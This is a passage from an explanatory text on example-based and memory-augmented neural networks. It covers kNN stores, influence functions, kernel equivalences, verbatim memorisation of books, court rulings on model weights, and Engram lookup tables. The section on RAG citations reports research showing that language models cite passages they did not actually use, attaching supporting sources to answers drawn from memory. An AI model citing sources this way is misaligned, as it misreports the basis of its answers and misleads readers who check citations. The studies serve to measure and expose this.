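The final probability of 0.53 for Paris is the sum of 0.23 from the store and 0.30 from the network. We can trace the store's share to two sentences, but the network's share comes from its weights, with no list of examples to explain it. An image store that predicts only by a vote among neighbours doesn't have this problem, because those neighbours account for the whole prediction.

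The calculation also takes the distances as given. They come from an encoder with millions of weights, and a list of neighbours doesn't show why the encoder placed one item closer than another. If a misclassified photograph has neighbours with similar backgrounds, a person may suspect the background caused the mistake, but they would have to change the background and search again to test this.

A prediction can also draw on far more neighbours than anyone would read. The original kNN-LM fetched 1,024 for every word. Sometimes this doesn't matter, as in the rugby example, where one neighbour had 99.8% of the weight. But in an image store that uses rank voting with 100 neighbours, the ten nearest account for only 43% of the vote.

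Su, Li and Lease (2023) describe a trade-off in *Wrapper Boxes*. When a prediction depends on many training examples, showing all of them overloads the reader, and showing only a few leaves the explanation incomplete. A model that uses only a few examples can show them all but may be less accurate. They also note that the nearest few neighbours may favour a different label from the full set, and they suggest showing nearby examples whose majority agrees with the prediction. This makes the explanation look consistent, but it can hide a disagreement that would have warned the reader.

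### Citations to passages the model did not use

A RAG system often adds citations to its answers, but the network writes these citations itself, so they are not a record of what it used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite a passage that happens to agree. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. Readers can't detect it by checking the passage, because the passage does support the statement.

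Researchers tested Command R+, a model from Cohere with 104 billion weights, on questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage for that phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was a random one, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but had not cited. These percentages exclude the roughly one third of new answers in which the phrase did not reappear.

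Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and counted every answer. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though its input still included the Ledger article. The citation switched in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 2.9% on a set of web-page questions.

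These rates are much lower than 57%, perhaps partly because of the citation format. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so a model could cite the altered passage only in place of the original. They also point out that the altered passage contains the words of the answer, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

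They also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. However, the agents had been trained to run their own searches and could not do so here.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where an answer comes from. They replaced a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gives the false date must have used the passages, while one that still gives the original date answered from memory.

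| Model | Answers from memory | Share of these with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited a passage about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. The rates in the middle column depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the seven-billion-weight model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The test left out about a fifth of the answers because they contained neither date. An early version of the experiment changed the date in the passages but not in their titles, so models could still read the true date in the titles, which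 roughly doubled the measured rates.

A second model is usually used to check citations by judging whether the cited passage supports the statement. Abbas and colleagues found that this check did no better than chance at identifying answers that the first model gave from memory. They conclude that such checks cannot detect the problem, because a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. But in their experiment the passages no longer agreed with those answers. For the seven-billion-weight model, none of the passages cited for answers from memory contained the date in the answer, and a simple comparison of dates would have caught this. The result therefore mainly shows that the checking model overlooked changed numbers. Their conclusion applies better to ordinary use, where passages are mostly accurate and can support an answer even when the model gave it from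 memory.

The best warning sign that an answer came from memory was a comparison of the probabilities the model assigned to the date with and without the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.79 on average. However, it measures what the model could recall rather than what it used to answer. The seven-billion-weight model could give the date without any passages in 220 cases, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. At best, 45% of the flagged answers came from memory, so most warnings would be wrong.

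van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the network's internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to add a citation. Values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, although the question was identical in both runs. Apparently, the network marks a name that appears in both the document and the question, and later layers use this mark when they decide whether to cite. The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most important. A citation can therefore result from matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The detailed analysis covers only one model and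 short sentences built from a template.

Predictions from limited memory language models such as Co-LMLM are easier to trace, because a reader can see which entry filled each gap in the text. The rest of the sentence still comes from the model's weights.

### Networks that decide by comparing examples

Some researchers keep the network's embeddings but replace its final decision with one based on examples. Su and colleagues trace this idea to a 1999 proposal to run a nearest-neighbour search on a network's internal values. Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours (2018) applied it to modern networks by searching for neighbours at every layer, which takes a lot of storage and computation.

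Su and colleagues' wrapper box takes only the embeddings from the layer before a network's output and passes them to a simple method such as k-NN, which makes the prediction. Its examples explain its own predictions, not the network's, because it doesn't try to imitate the network and may disagree with it. The researchers tested three networks on detecting toxic statements and on judging how two sentences relate. Replacing the final layer with k-NN changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case.

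They also counted how many training examples someone would have to remove to change a prediction. For k-NN, the median was 211 out of about 6,900 toxic and harmless statements, and about 78 in the much larger set of sentence pairs. A prediction therefore rarely depends on a single example, and a leave-one-out calculation would usually show no change in the label. Another of their methods summarises all the training examples as two or three cluster centres and picks the closest. It was nearly as accurate, but changing a prediction about a statement took a median of 6,377 deletions. These counts cover only removals from the final step, because the network that produced the embeddings had already trained on all the examples.

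*Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) describes NN-kNN, in which the comparison with examples is part of the network. Each stored example has a radius and a weight. An example affects the prediction only if the query falls roughly within its radius, and its weight determines how much it counts. Training adjusts the radii and weights together with the encoder. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, a version that compared each query with 500 examples reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary network of similar design and 64.7% for plain k-NN using the ordinary network's embeddings. On photographs of house numbers, however, plain k-NN did as well as NN-kNN.

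The explanations varied in quality. For the film review "I loved looking at this movie", the most active example was "I loved this film", a sensible match. The next most active was a negative review with a joke about rushing to the theatre. The researchers have not yet formally tested whether people find such explanations helpful. Deleting an example is also less exact than in a plain store, because the trained radii and weights depend on all the examples.

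*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) describes networks, developed at the company BrainChip, that identify a training example without searching a store. In the main version, the network splits into two branches. One predicts the label, and the other predicts the index number of a training image that resembles the input. The label doesn't depend on the chosen image, so the image can't be the reason for it. In a network trained on 30% of a collection of handwritten digits, the label branch was right for 98.9% of new images, but the other branch's top-ranked image showed the right digit only 79.7% of the time.

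A version with a single branch takes its label from the chosen image, which ties the explanation to the prediction but makes the prediction much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, this version reached 30.3% accuracy when trained to recognise each individual image and 65.1% when half of the training targets were other images of the same category, compared with 83.2% for the two-branch network. Even here, the network chooses the image using weights shaped by all the training images, so the image is a good match but not the sole cause of the prediction. The output layer needs one unit per training image, or per image in the largest category, which limits the method to fairly small collections.

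### Estimating influence in ordinary networks

For an ordinary network, the exact way to measure an example's effect is to train again without it. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They use gradients, which describe how the loss changes as each weight changes. If a network has n training examples, removing the example z changes its loss on a test item x by approximately

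$$\Delta L(x)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Here ∇L(x) and ∇L(z) are the gradients for the two items. H, called the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average gradient changes as the weights change. A positive result means z helped the model with x, because the loss on x would be higher without z.

We can apply the same approximation to the average weight of the plums in the fruit example. The heavier of the two plums is 40 g above their average of 100 g. The method estimates that removing it lowers the average by 40/2 = 20 g, to 80 g, but the true new average is 60 g. The estimated threshold between plums and apples would then be 120 g instead of the correct 110 g. For a simple average, this error shrinks as the number of items n grows, because the estimated change is (n − 1)/n times the true one.

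The first obstacle in large networks is the amount of computation, which Su and colleagues say is proportional to np² + p³ for p weights. With a billion weights, H alone would have 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave out most of the weights. For example, *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) estimates influence only through a small set of weights added for further training.

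Schoenegger and Roth explain that influence functions sometimes give poor estimates of the effects of retraining a deep network, partly because the retrained network can end up with quite different weights and predictions. A few training examples, often unusual or mislabelled ones, also tend to rank highly for many different outputs. The method may underestimate the influence of examples that the network already predicts with confidence, because their gradients are small.

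Su and colleagues compared how often k-NN and an influence-based method could find a set of examples whose removal changes a prediction. The influence-based method, applied to a linear classifier using the same embeddings, succeeded for 27% of the toxic and harmless statements and 0.4% of the sentence pairs, while k-NN succeeded every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the influence-based method was designed for tasks with two categories and the sentence-pair task has more. k-NN is also practically guaranteed to succeed, since neighbours with the predicted label can be removed until another label wins.

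For text, searching for matching words is much faster. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses an infini-gram index to find passages in a language model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It searches trillions of tokens and shows users the matching documents within seconds. This works only for models whose developers make the training data available, such as the institute's own OLMo models.

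A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. If thousands of pages contain the same sentence, the model would probably have written it without the page shown. It might also have put together a common phrase without copying it. And if the model learned a fact from a document that used different words, the search won't find that document.

### Choosing a few useful examples

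Influence estimates rank the whole training set, but people can read only a few examples, so the obvious choice is to show the most influential ones. Schoenegger and Roth tested this with three language models of about 0.5 to 1 billion weights and about 87,000 training examples. They approximated the gradient for a model's output with a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients and scored the fit in decibels. At 0 dB, the average is no better than a gradient of zero, and each additional 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller.

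| Ten examples chosen by | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated influence | −22 to −23 dB |
| Random choice | −2.6 dB |
| Lowest estimated influence | −0.1 dB |
| Most words in common with the output | +22.2 dB |
| Words in common, plus coverage of other candidates | +30.0 dB |

The most influential examples did far worse than random ones, partly because they are often outliers or nearly identical to each other. Schoenegger and Roth therefore proposed a rule that also considers how well the chosen examples represent the other top candidates. The rule raised the score for word overlap by almost 8 dB. It also improved the selections based on influence, but these still did far worse than random ones.

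The scoring method may partly explain this. The weights of the average must add up to 1, so examples with large gradients can easily overshoot the target. Examples with gradients near zero automatically score close to 0 dB, which may be why the least influential examples seem to do so well. The researchers also checked whether training briefly on the chosen examples made the original output more likely. The correlation between this effect and the score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those above 0 dB, so high scores do seem informative. The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether people would learn more from the examples that scored well.

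### Whether examples help people

Examples can make a wrong prediction more convincing. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 60 people and pictures of 200 bird species. Each participant saw a picture, a classifier's label for it and five training images, then decided whether the label was right. When all five images showed the predicted species, people were right 54.6% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing at random. When the images showed the classifier's five most likely species, one image for each, people were right 64.6% of the time.

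The first set can mislead people because the system picks the images of the predicted species that look most like the input, so they seem to support the label even when it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same bird collection, in which people who saw such images accepted 81.5% of the wrong predictions. Images of other likely species let people compare the alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a second network to compare each picture with its nearest neighbour from each likely species, which raised the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.8% to 88.6%.

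Examples also seem to affect how people judge mistakes. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an experiment by Kenny and colleagues in which people judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits. People who saw similar training images rated the network's errors as less incorrect than people who saw none did. The images may have helped them understand why the network confused two digits, but they could also make people too forgiving.

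In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whether a classifier would label an image correctly. Their predictions improved when they could see the image's nearest neighbours, and the improvement was related to how similar the neighbours were to the image. In some cases, people's judgement of what the image showed also seemed to shift towards the classifier's. This matters if their job is to notice and correct the classifier's mistakes.

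A fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) looked at text instead of images. Participants called the evidence about a claim useful more often than any other information, whichever type of explanation came with it. They used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could often tell good advice from bad.

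## How far ordinary neural networks also store their training data

The weights of an ordinary neural network can hold many of its training examples, even though the network doesn't keep a list of them. A short calculation rewrites the weights of a network's most common component as a store of everything that passed through it during training. Some large language models can also reproduce long passages of novels word for word.

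### A linear layer as a store

A linear layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a table of weights W to give the output y = Wx. Most of a typical network's weights are in such layers. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a program calculates how the loss L changes with the layer's output and shifts the weights to reduce it. For a training input $x_t$ with output $y_t$, the shift is

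$$\Delta W=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}\,x_t^{\top}=e_t x_t^{\top}.$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The error signal $e_t$ gives the direction in which the output should have moved. After T steps from the starting weights $W_0$, the weights are $W=W_0+\sum_t e_t x_t^{\top}$, so the output for a new input x is

$$Wx=W_0x+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(x_t^{\top}x).$$

The product $x_t^{\top}x$ measures the similarity between the training input and the new one. The layer therefore gives the same output as a store that holds every training input with its error signal and adds up the error signals, weighted by similarity. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this result to work from 1964 on the perceptron, an early one-layer network. The equivalence is exact, but the store grows with every training step while W stays the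 same size.

Suppose W has two numbers, both starting at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the error signal is the target minus the output.

| Training input | Target | Output at that step | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

The final weights are 2 × (1, 0) + 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.28, 3.04), which give an output of 7.32 for the new input (1, 1). The store gives the same output, because the new input's similarities to the two training inputs are 1 and 1.4, and 2 × 1 + 3.8 × 1.4 = 7.32.

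However, this store doesn't allow exact deletion. If we remove the first entry, the output falls to 5.32. If we instead retrain without the first example, the second example's error signal is 5, and the output is 7. Each error signal depends on the weights at that moment, which depend on every earlier example.

Irie and colleagues recorded the inputs to every layer while they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Training took 3,000 steps with 128 images each, so they recorded 384,000 inputs per layer. For each test image, they added up the similarities to the recorded inputs for each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the highest total matched the network's answer for 84.7% of the images the network classified correctly and 60.1% of those it got wrong. Single recorded inputs were a less reliable guide. For one picture of a 6, some of the most similar inputs came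 from 0s. The totals leave out the error signals, which are half of the formula.

In the dual form, catastrophic forgetting comes from new entries interfering with old ones that are still stored. When the researchers trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The sum still contained every digit entry, and leaving out the clothing entries would have restored the earlier accuracy. One handwritten 1 closely matched the stored 1s, but it also matched dresses, which had the label 3, and the network classified it as a 3. An image store that uses only the nearest neighbours avoids much of this interference, whereas a linear layer adds up all its entries every time.

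Irie and colleagues also analysed a small language model. For the words "Her principal" in an article about a warship, the most similar training passages were about other warships and included "Her main battery guns". A sentence about the singer Nina Simone that began "Her first hit song" was not among them, despite its similar structure. This analysis is impossible if nobody recorded the network's inputs during training. Storing them also takes so much space that these experiments used only small networks.

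### Whole networks as kernel machines

The dual form covers one layer at a time. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a similar claim about whole networks. A kernel machine predicts with the formula

$$y=\sum_i a_i K(x,x_i)+b,$$

where the kernel K measures the similarity between the query x and a stored example $x_i$, $a_i$ is that example's coefficient, and b is a constant.

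The argument starts from how a network's output for x changes during training. If the steps are infinitely small, the rate of change is

$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i L_i'\,K_t(x,x_i),\qquad K_t(x,x_i)=\nabla y(x)\cdot\nabla y(x_i).$$

Here $L_i'$ is the slope of the loss for example i, and the gradient ∇y(x) describes how the output for x changes with each weight. Two inputs are similar in this sense if changing the weights to alter the output for one also alters the output for the other. Adding up the changes over training gives a formula of the required form, where K is the total of $K_t$ over training, b is the network's output before training, and $a_i$ is the average of $-L_i'$, weighted by $K_t(x,x_i)$. Influence functions also compare gradients, but usually only at the final weights.

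Domingos concludes that a network's weights are effectively "a superposition of the training examples", and doubts that deep learning works by discovering new ways to represent data. On this view, a deep network memorises its training examples and compares each query with all of them at once.

The query x appears in the weighting, so each $a_i$ changes from one query to the next. The starting output b also depends on x. Domingos acknowledges both points, but they weaken the claim considerably. If the coefficients may depend on the query, one stored example is enough to fit any function f wherever the kernel is not zero, by setting $a_1(x)=(f(x)-b)/K(x,x_1)$.

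In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) find these changing coefficients hard to interpret. They point out that the rate at which the network's output changes at any one moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. They also extend the theorem to training with steps of ordinary size, where it holds only up to an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes.

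Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the approximation by following the weights along each actual training step and writing the finished network as a sum of kernel machines, one per step. For classifiers with the usual loss, they combined these into a single kernel machine with fixed coefficients. Their method treats the logarithm of each label's probability as the output. The loss is minus the output for the right label, so its slope with respect to that output is always −1, which keeps the coefficients fixed. The network must also start by giving the same output for every input, which they arranged by setting the last layer's weights to zero. In their experiments, the formula reproduced the outputs of small networks to the limit of the computer's precision.

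This answers the objection to the original coefficients, at least for such classifiers. But the calculation needs the network's weights from every training step, and a finished network doesn't contain them. The similarity measure in these kernel machines also comes from training, and all the examples together shape it. In the fruit example, someone chose in advance to compare fruits by their weight in grams, and the predictions otherwise came from the stored fruits. The similarity measure matters a lot, as the image stores showed, because their accuracy depended heavily on the encoder's training.

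### Image generators as mosaics of training patches

For some image generators, researchers can predict individual outputs from the training images without recording the training. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. During training, it receives noisy versions of the training images and learns to estimate the clean ones. For a finite set of images $x_i$ and noise of strength σ, the best possible estimate from a noisy picture x is

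$$\hat x=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j\exp(-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

This is a weighted vote among stored images, in which closer images count more. As the noise shrinks, the nearest training image takes nearly all the weight, so a perfect diffusion model would produce only copies of its training images. Real diffusion models mostly produce new images, so they must fall short of the ideal in some systematic way.

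Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, explain this with two restrictions on convolutional networks, a standard design for images. These networks calculate each pixel from a limited patch around it and use the same calculation everywhere in the picture. The best estimate under these restrictions comes from comparing each noisy patch with patches from anywhere in the training images and averaging the central pixels of those training patches. Different parts of a picture can then follow different training images, forming a mosaic. Overlapping patches have to fit together locally, but distant parts don't have to match, which could explain why image generators sometimes draw people with too many limbs.

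Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by generating pictures from the same starting noise with their formula and with trained networks, then comparing the results. They had to fit one quantity to each network, the patch size at each noise level. On four collections of small images, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. For a network that also had attention layers, which can connect distant parts of a picture, it was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. Large commercial image generators rely heavily on attention and also follow text prompts, so the theory probably describes them less well.

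A later paper, *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), attributes the first restriction to the images rather than to the network's design. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly related, and even the best purely linear method of removing noise relies mainly on nearby pixels. A formula based on these relationships matched trained networks more closely than the earlier formula did, and it still calculates its pictures from the training images.

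### How much text people can get back out

Researchers can test whether a language model has stored a training text by giving it the start and checking whether it continues the text word for word. A match does not prove storage, because a good model can also guess predictable text that it never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training texts with similar texts that the model cannot have memorised.

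One study tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from afterwards. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the earlier passages. It did the same for 1.84% of the later ones, which is the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. Exact matches of 50 tokens were rarer, at 0.74% and 0.04%, but they are much better evidence of memorisation.

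Books gave far higher figures. The researchers calculated how likely Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta released in 2024, was to produce each 50-token stretch of four books after reading the 50 tokens before it. They compared each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. From the newer books, they removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. A stretch of the older book counted as memorised if the model was more likely to produce it than any remaining stretch of the newer one.

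By this standard, the model had memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%) and just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%). The share was 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, and close to zero for a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

The thresholds are extremely low. For *The Da Vinci Code*, a stretch had to have a probability above $10^{-21}$, which is equivalent to a probability of about 0.38 for each of its 50 tokens. No ordinary prose in the newer book was that predictable to the model, but nobody could extract a stretch at this threshold by sampling. If a text has probability p, the chance of generating it at least once in n attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Reaching a 95% chance with $p=10^{-21}$ takes about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

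Cooper and colleagues therefore define extractable memorisation by two conditions. The text must be more likely than the comparison allows for, and a fixed procedure must be almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. When the procedure needed a 95% chance of success within 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met both conditions for exact copies, and 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. These tests also supply the 50 tokens before each stretch, so they measure what someone who already has part of the book could extract.

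### The German and British rulings

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered whether a model's weights contain copies in the legal sense. They came to different conclusions.

In the German case, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court held that this was so even though the lyrics existed only as numbers spread across the weights, because they could be read again with technical means. German law, following EU rules, allows copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers analysing works, not storing them in a model. At the time of the judgment, OpenAI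 could still appeal.

A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by Getty Images, a photo agency, against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which apparently took place outside the UK. The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. The judge accepted that such a copy can be intangible, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. In December, Getty received permission to appeal on this point.

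The two cases involved different kinds of model and different evidence, so the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other. The results for Llama 3.1 70B suggest that the answer can differ between works in the same model, since it had memorised most of one novel and almost nothing of another. The Munich court relied on lyrics that were easy to extract, and it is unclear how its reasoning would apply to text that a model has memorised but nobody could extract in practice.

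### How Engram looks up short phrases

Some developers deliberately give a network a place for memorised details. Engram, the learned lookup table that Cheng and colleagues introduced, adds one to an ordinary language model. At each token, it works in five steps:

1. It replaces each token by a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. This cut a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
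2. It takes the phrases made up of the last two and the last three tokens, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. It puts each phrase through eight fixed formulas, which give a row number in each of eight separate tables.
4. It fetches the vectors in these 16 rows and joins them into one long vector e.
5. It compares e with the network's current state h and adds the result to that state, scaled by how well the two fit.

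With about 99,000 standard tokens, there are nearly $10^{15}$ possible three-token phrases, so different phrases have to share rows. Using several tables helps tell them apart. Suppose "of" is token 4 and "Wales" is token 9. A table with seven rows might choose the phrase's row by calculating 3 × 4 + 5 × 9 = 57 and taking the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 1. The phrase made of tokens 2 and 6 gives 36, which also leaves 1, so the two phrases share a row. A second table with five rows might use 2 × 4 + 3 × 9 = 35, which leaves 0 when divided by 5. The other phrase gives 22, which leaves 2, so the phrases have different rows in this table. Engram's real formulas are more complicated and its tables far larger, but they work on the same principle.

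The scaling factor in the last step, called the gate, is a number between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(W_Ke)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $W_K$ is a trained table of weights, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of entries in the vector, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the fetched vectors don't suit the context, for instance because they mostly reflect a different phrase in the same row, the gate moves towards 0 and the network largely ignores them.

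Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. They removed 17 of the 72 experts the model chooses from in each layer and used the 5.7 billion weights this freed for Engram. The versions with and without Engram both had 26.7 billion weights and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
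|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA, obscure subjects | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| BBH, reasoning | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Surprisingly, a table of phrases helped more with reasoning than with obscure facts. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the table saves the early layers work. An ordinary model can need six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, whereas a lookup could identify her almost at once. They found that the fifth layer of the model with Engram most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it, which supports this explanation.

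With the table switched off, the finished model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. This shows where the model stores its facts, but not that it stores more of them than a model without a table would. When a network trains with a table, storing the same facts elsewhere does less to improve its predictions.

### Phrase tables in the models of 2026

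DeepSeek has since built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, report that Engram's tables take up 203 GB, 40% of the model. Setting the tables to zero lowered the model's PopQA score from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gates while the model answered questions. For "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens that spell "Pianoplayers". The phrases ending in "The" were extremely common, while the table rows for the title had hardly been used in a sample of 115 million tokens. Across 4,000 questions, the gates tended to be larger for rarer phrases. When the researchers stored the tables with about one bit per number, the score fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and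 by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. The compressed model named the wrong author for *The Pianoplayers*, which is by Anthony Burgess.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights and another 51 billion in phrase tables. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) repeated the experiment of replacing some experts with tables while keeping the total size fixed. The best mixture slightly lowered the loss, from 1.202 to 1.197, but did not clearly improve scores on other tests.

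Adding tables on top of the existing experts worked better, though larger tables did not help on every test. In a smaller test model, tables with 20 times as many entries as the vocabulary raised accuracy on MATH from 32.5% to 37.4%. With 200 times as many entries as the vocabulary, accuracy was 35.3%, even though the loss kept falling. Scores on Chinese-language tests kept rising.

Large tables are attractive in practice because they barely slow a model down. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from cheaper memory while the first layers are still running. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, a table of 100 billion weights reduced speed by at most 2.8%.

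### Training a network to imitate a search

*MLP Memory* describes another way to replace a store with weights. The researchers first build a kNN-LM's store and run its search for every context in the training text, leaving out each context's own entry. They save the resulting probabilities for the next word. A separate network then learns to produce these probabilities directly from the language model's embedding of the context. For a context $c_t$ followed by the word $w_t$, its loss is

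$$L=0.4\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{kNN}\,\Vert\,p_{MLP})-0.6\,\log p_{MLP}(w_t\mid c_t).$$

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. The second rewards the network for predicting the word that actually came next. In use, the system mixes the network's predictions with the language model's, as in a kNN-LM, but no longer needs the store.

This replaced a 40 TB store for 5 billion tokens with a 4 GB network, which takes less than one byte per token. Infini-gram needs two bytes just to store the token itself. The first token of an answer arrived 5.6 times as fast as with a kNN-LM and 2.5 times as fast as with retrieved passages. With Mistral-7B, scores on five question sets rose by an average of 12.3% relative to the model alone. Accuracy on one of them, WebQA, rose from 29.3% to 37.5%.

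### Why nobody can read these memories

Each row of an Engram table has an address, and the dual form shows how far this lets people trace the row to training texts. Fetching a row is the same as multiplying the table by an input with a 1 at that row's position and 0 everywhere else. Two such inputs have a similarity of 1 if they point to the same row and 0 otherwise. With plain gradient descent, a row would therefore equal its starting value plus the error signals from every training passage that used it.

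Anyone with the training text could run the formulas over it and list those passages. But for a common phrase the list would be enormous, and it would include passages with unrelated phrases that share the row. It also would not show what each passage contributed to the row, because the error signals depended on the rest of the network at the time, and training normally discards them. The row is a list of numbers that has meaning only through the layers that use it. Changing it to correct one fact could alter the model's output for every other phrase that uses the row.

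The network in *MLP Memory* has no addressable entries because all its weights take part in every prediction, so users can no longer inspect the contexts that the original search would have returned.

Some of the same researchers have since returned to a readable store for facts that change. In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that putting knowledge into weights gives up "direct writability", since adding or revising a fact means training the memory again. Their system combines a frozen language model with two trained memories, and a small network sets how much each memory counts for every token. New facts go into a separate list of questions and answers. The small network does not set how much this list counts, because the list may be empty during training and the network would learn to ignore it. Instead, if a simple test finds that a stored answer fits the question,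 that answer counts for 80% of the prediction, enough to override the model and its trained memories.

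## Whether a model that looks up examples has learned

When someone adds a question and its answer to the list in Mixture-of-Memories, the system can use the new fact immediately, without any training. Some people would therefore deny that it has learned anything. Some of them hold that storing is not learning, or that learning means compressing data. Others argue that only the encoder has learned, or that a lookup table could behave intelligently without being intelligent.

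### Storing and learning

Storing examples may not seem like learning, since a person who files a letter unread hasn't learned its contents. In 1991, Aha and colleagues answered critics who had a related complaint, that methods which keep examples reveal little about the structure of the data.

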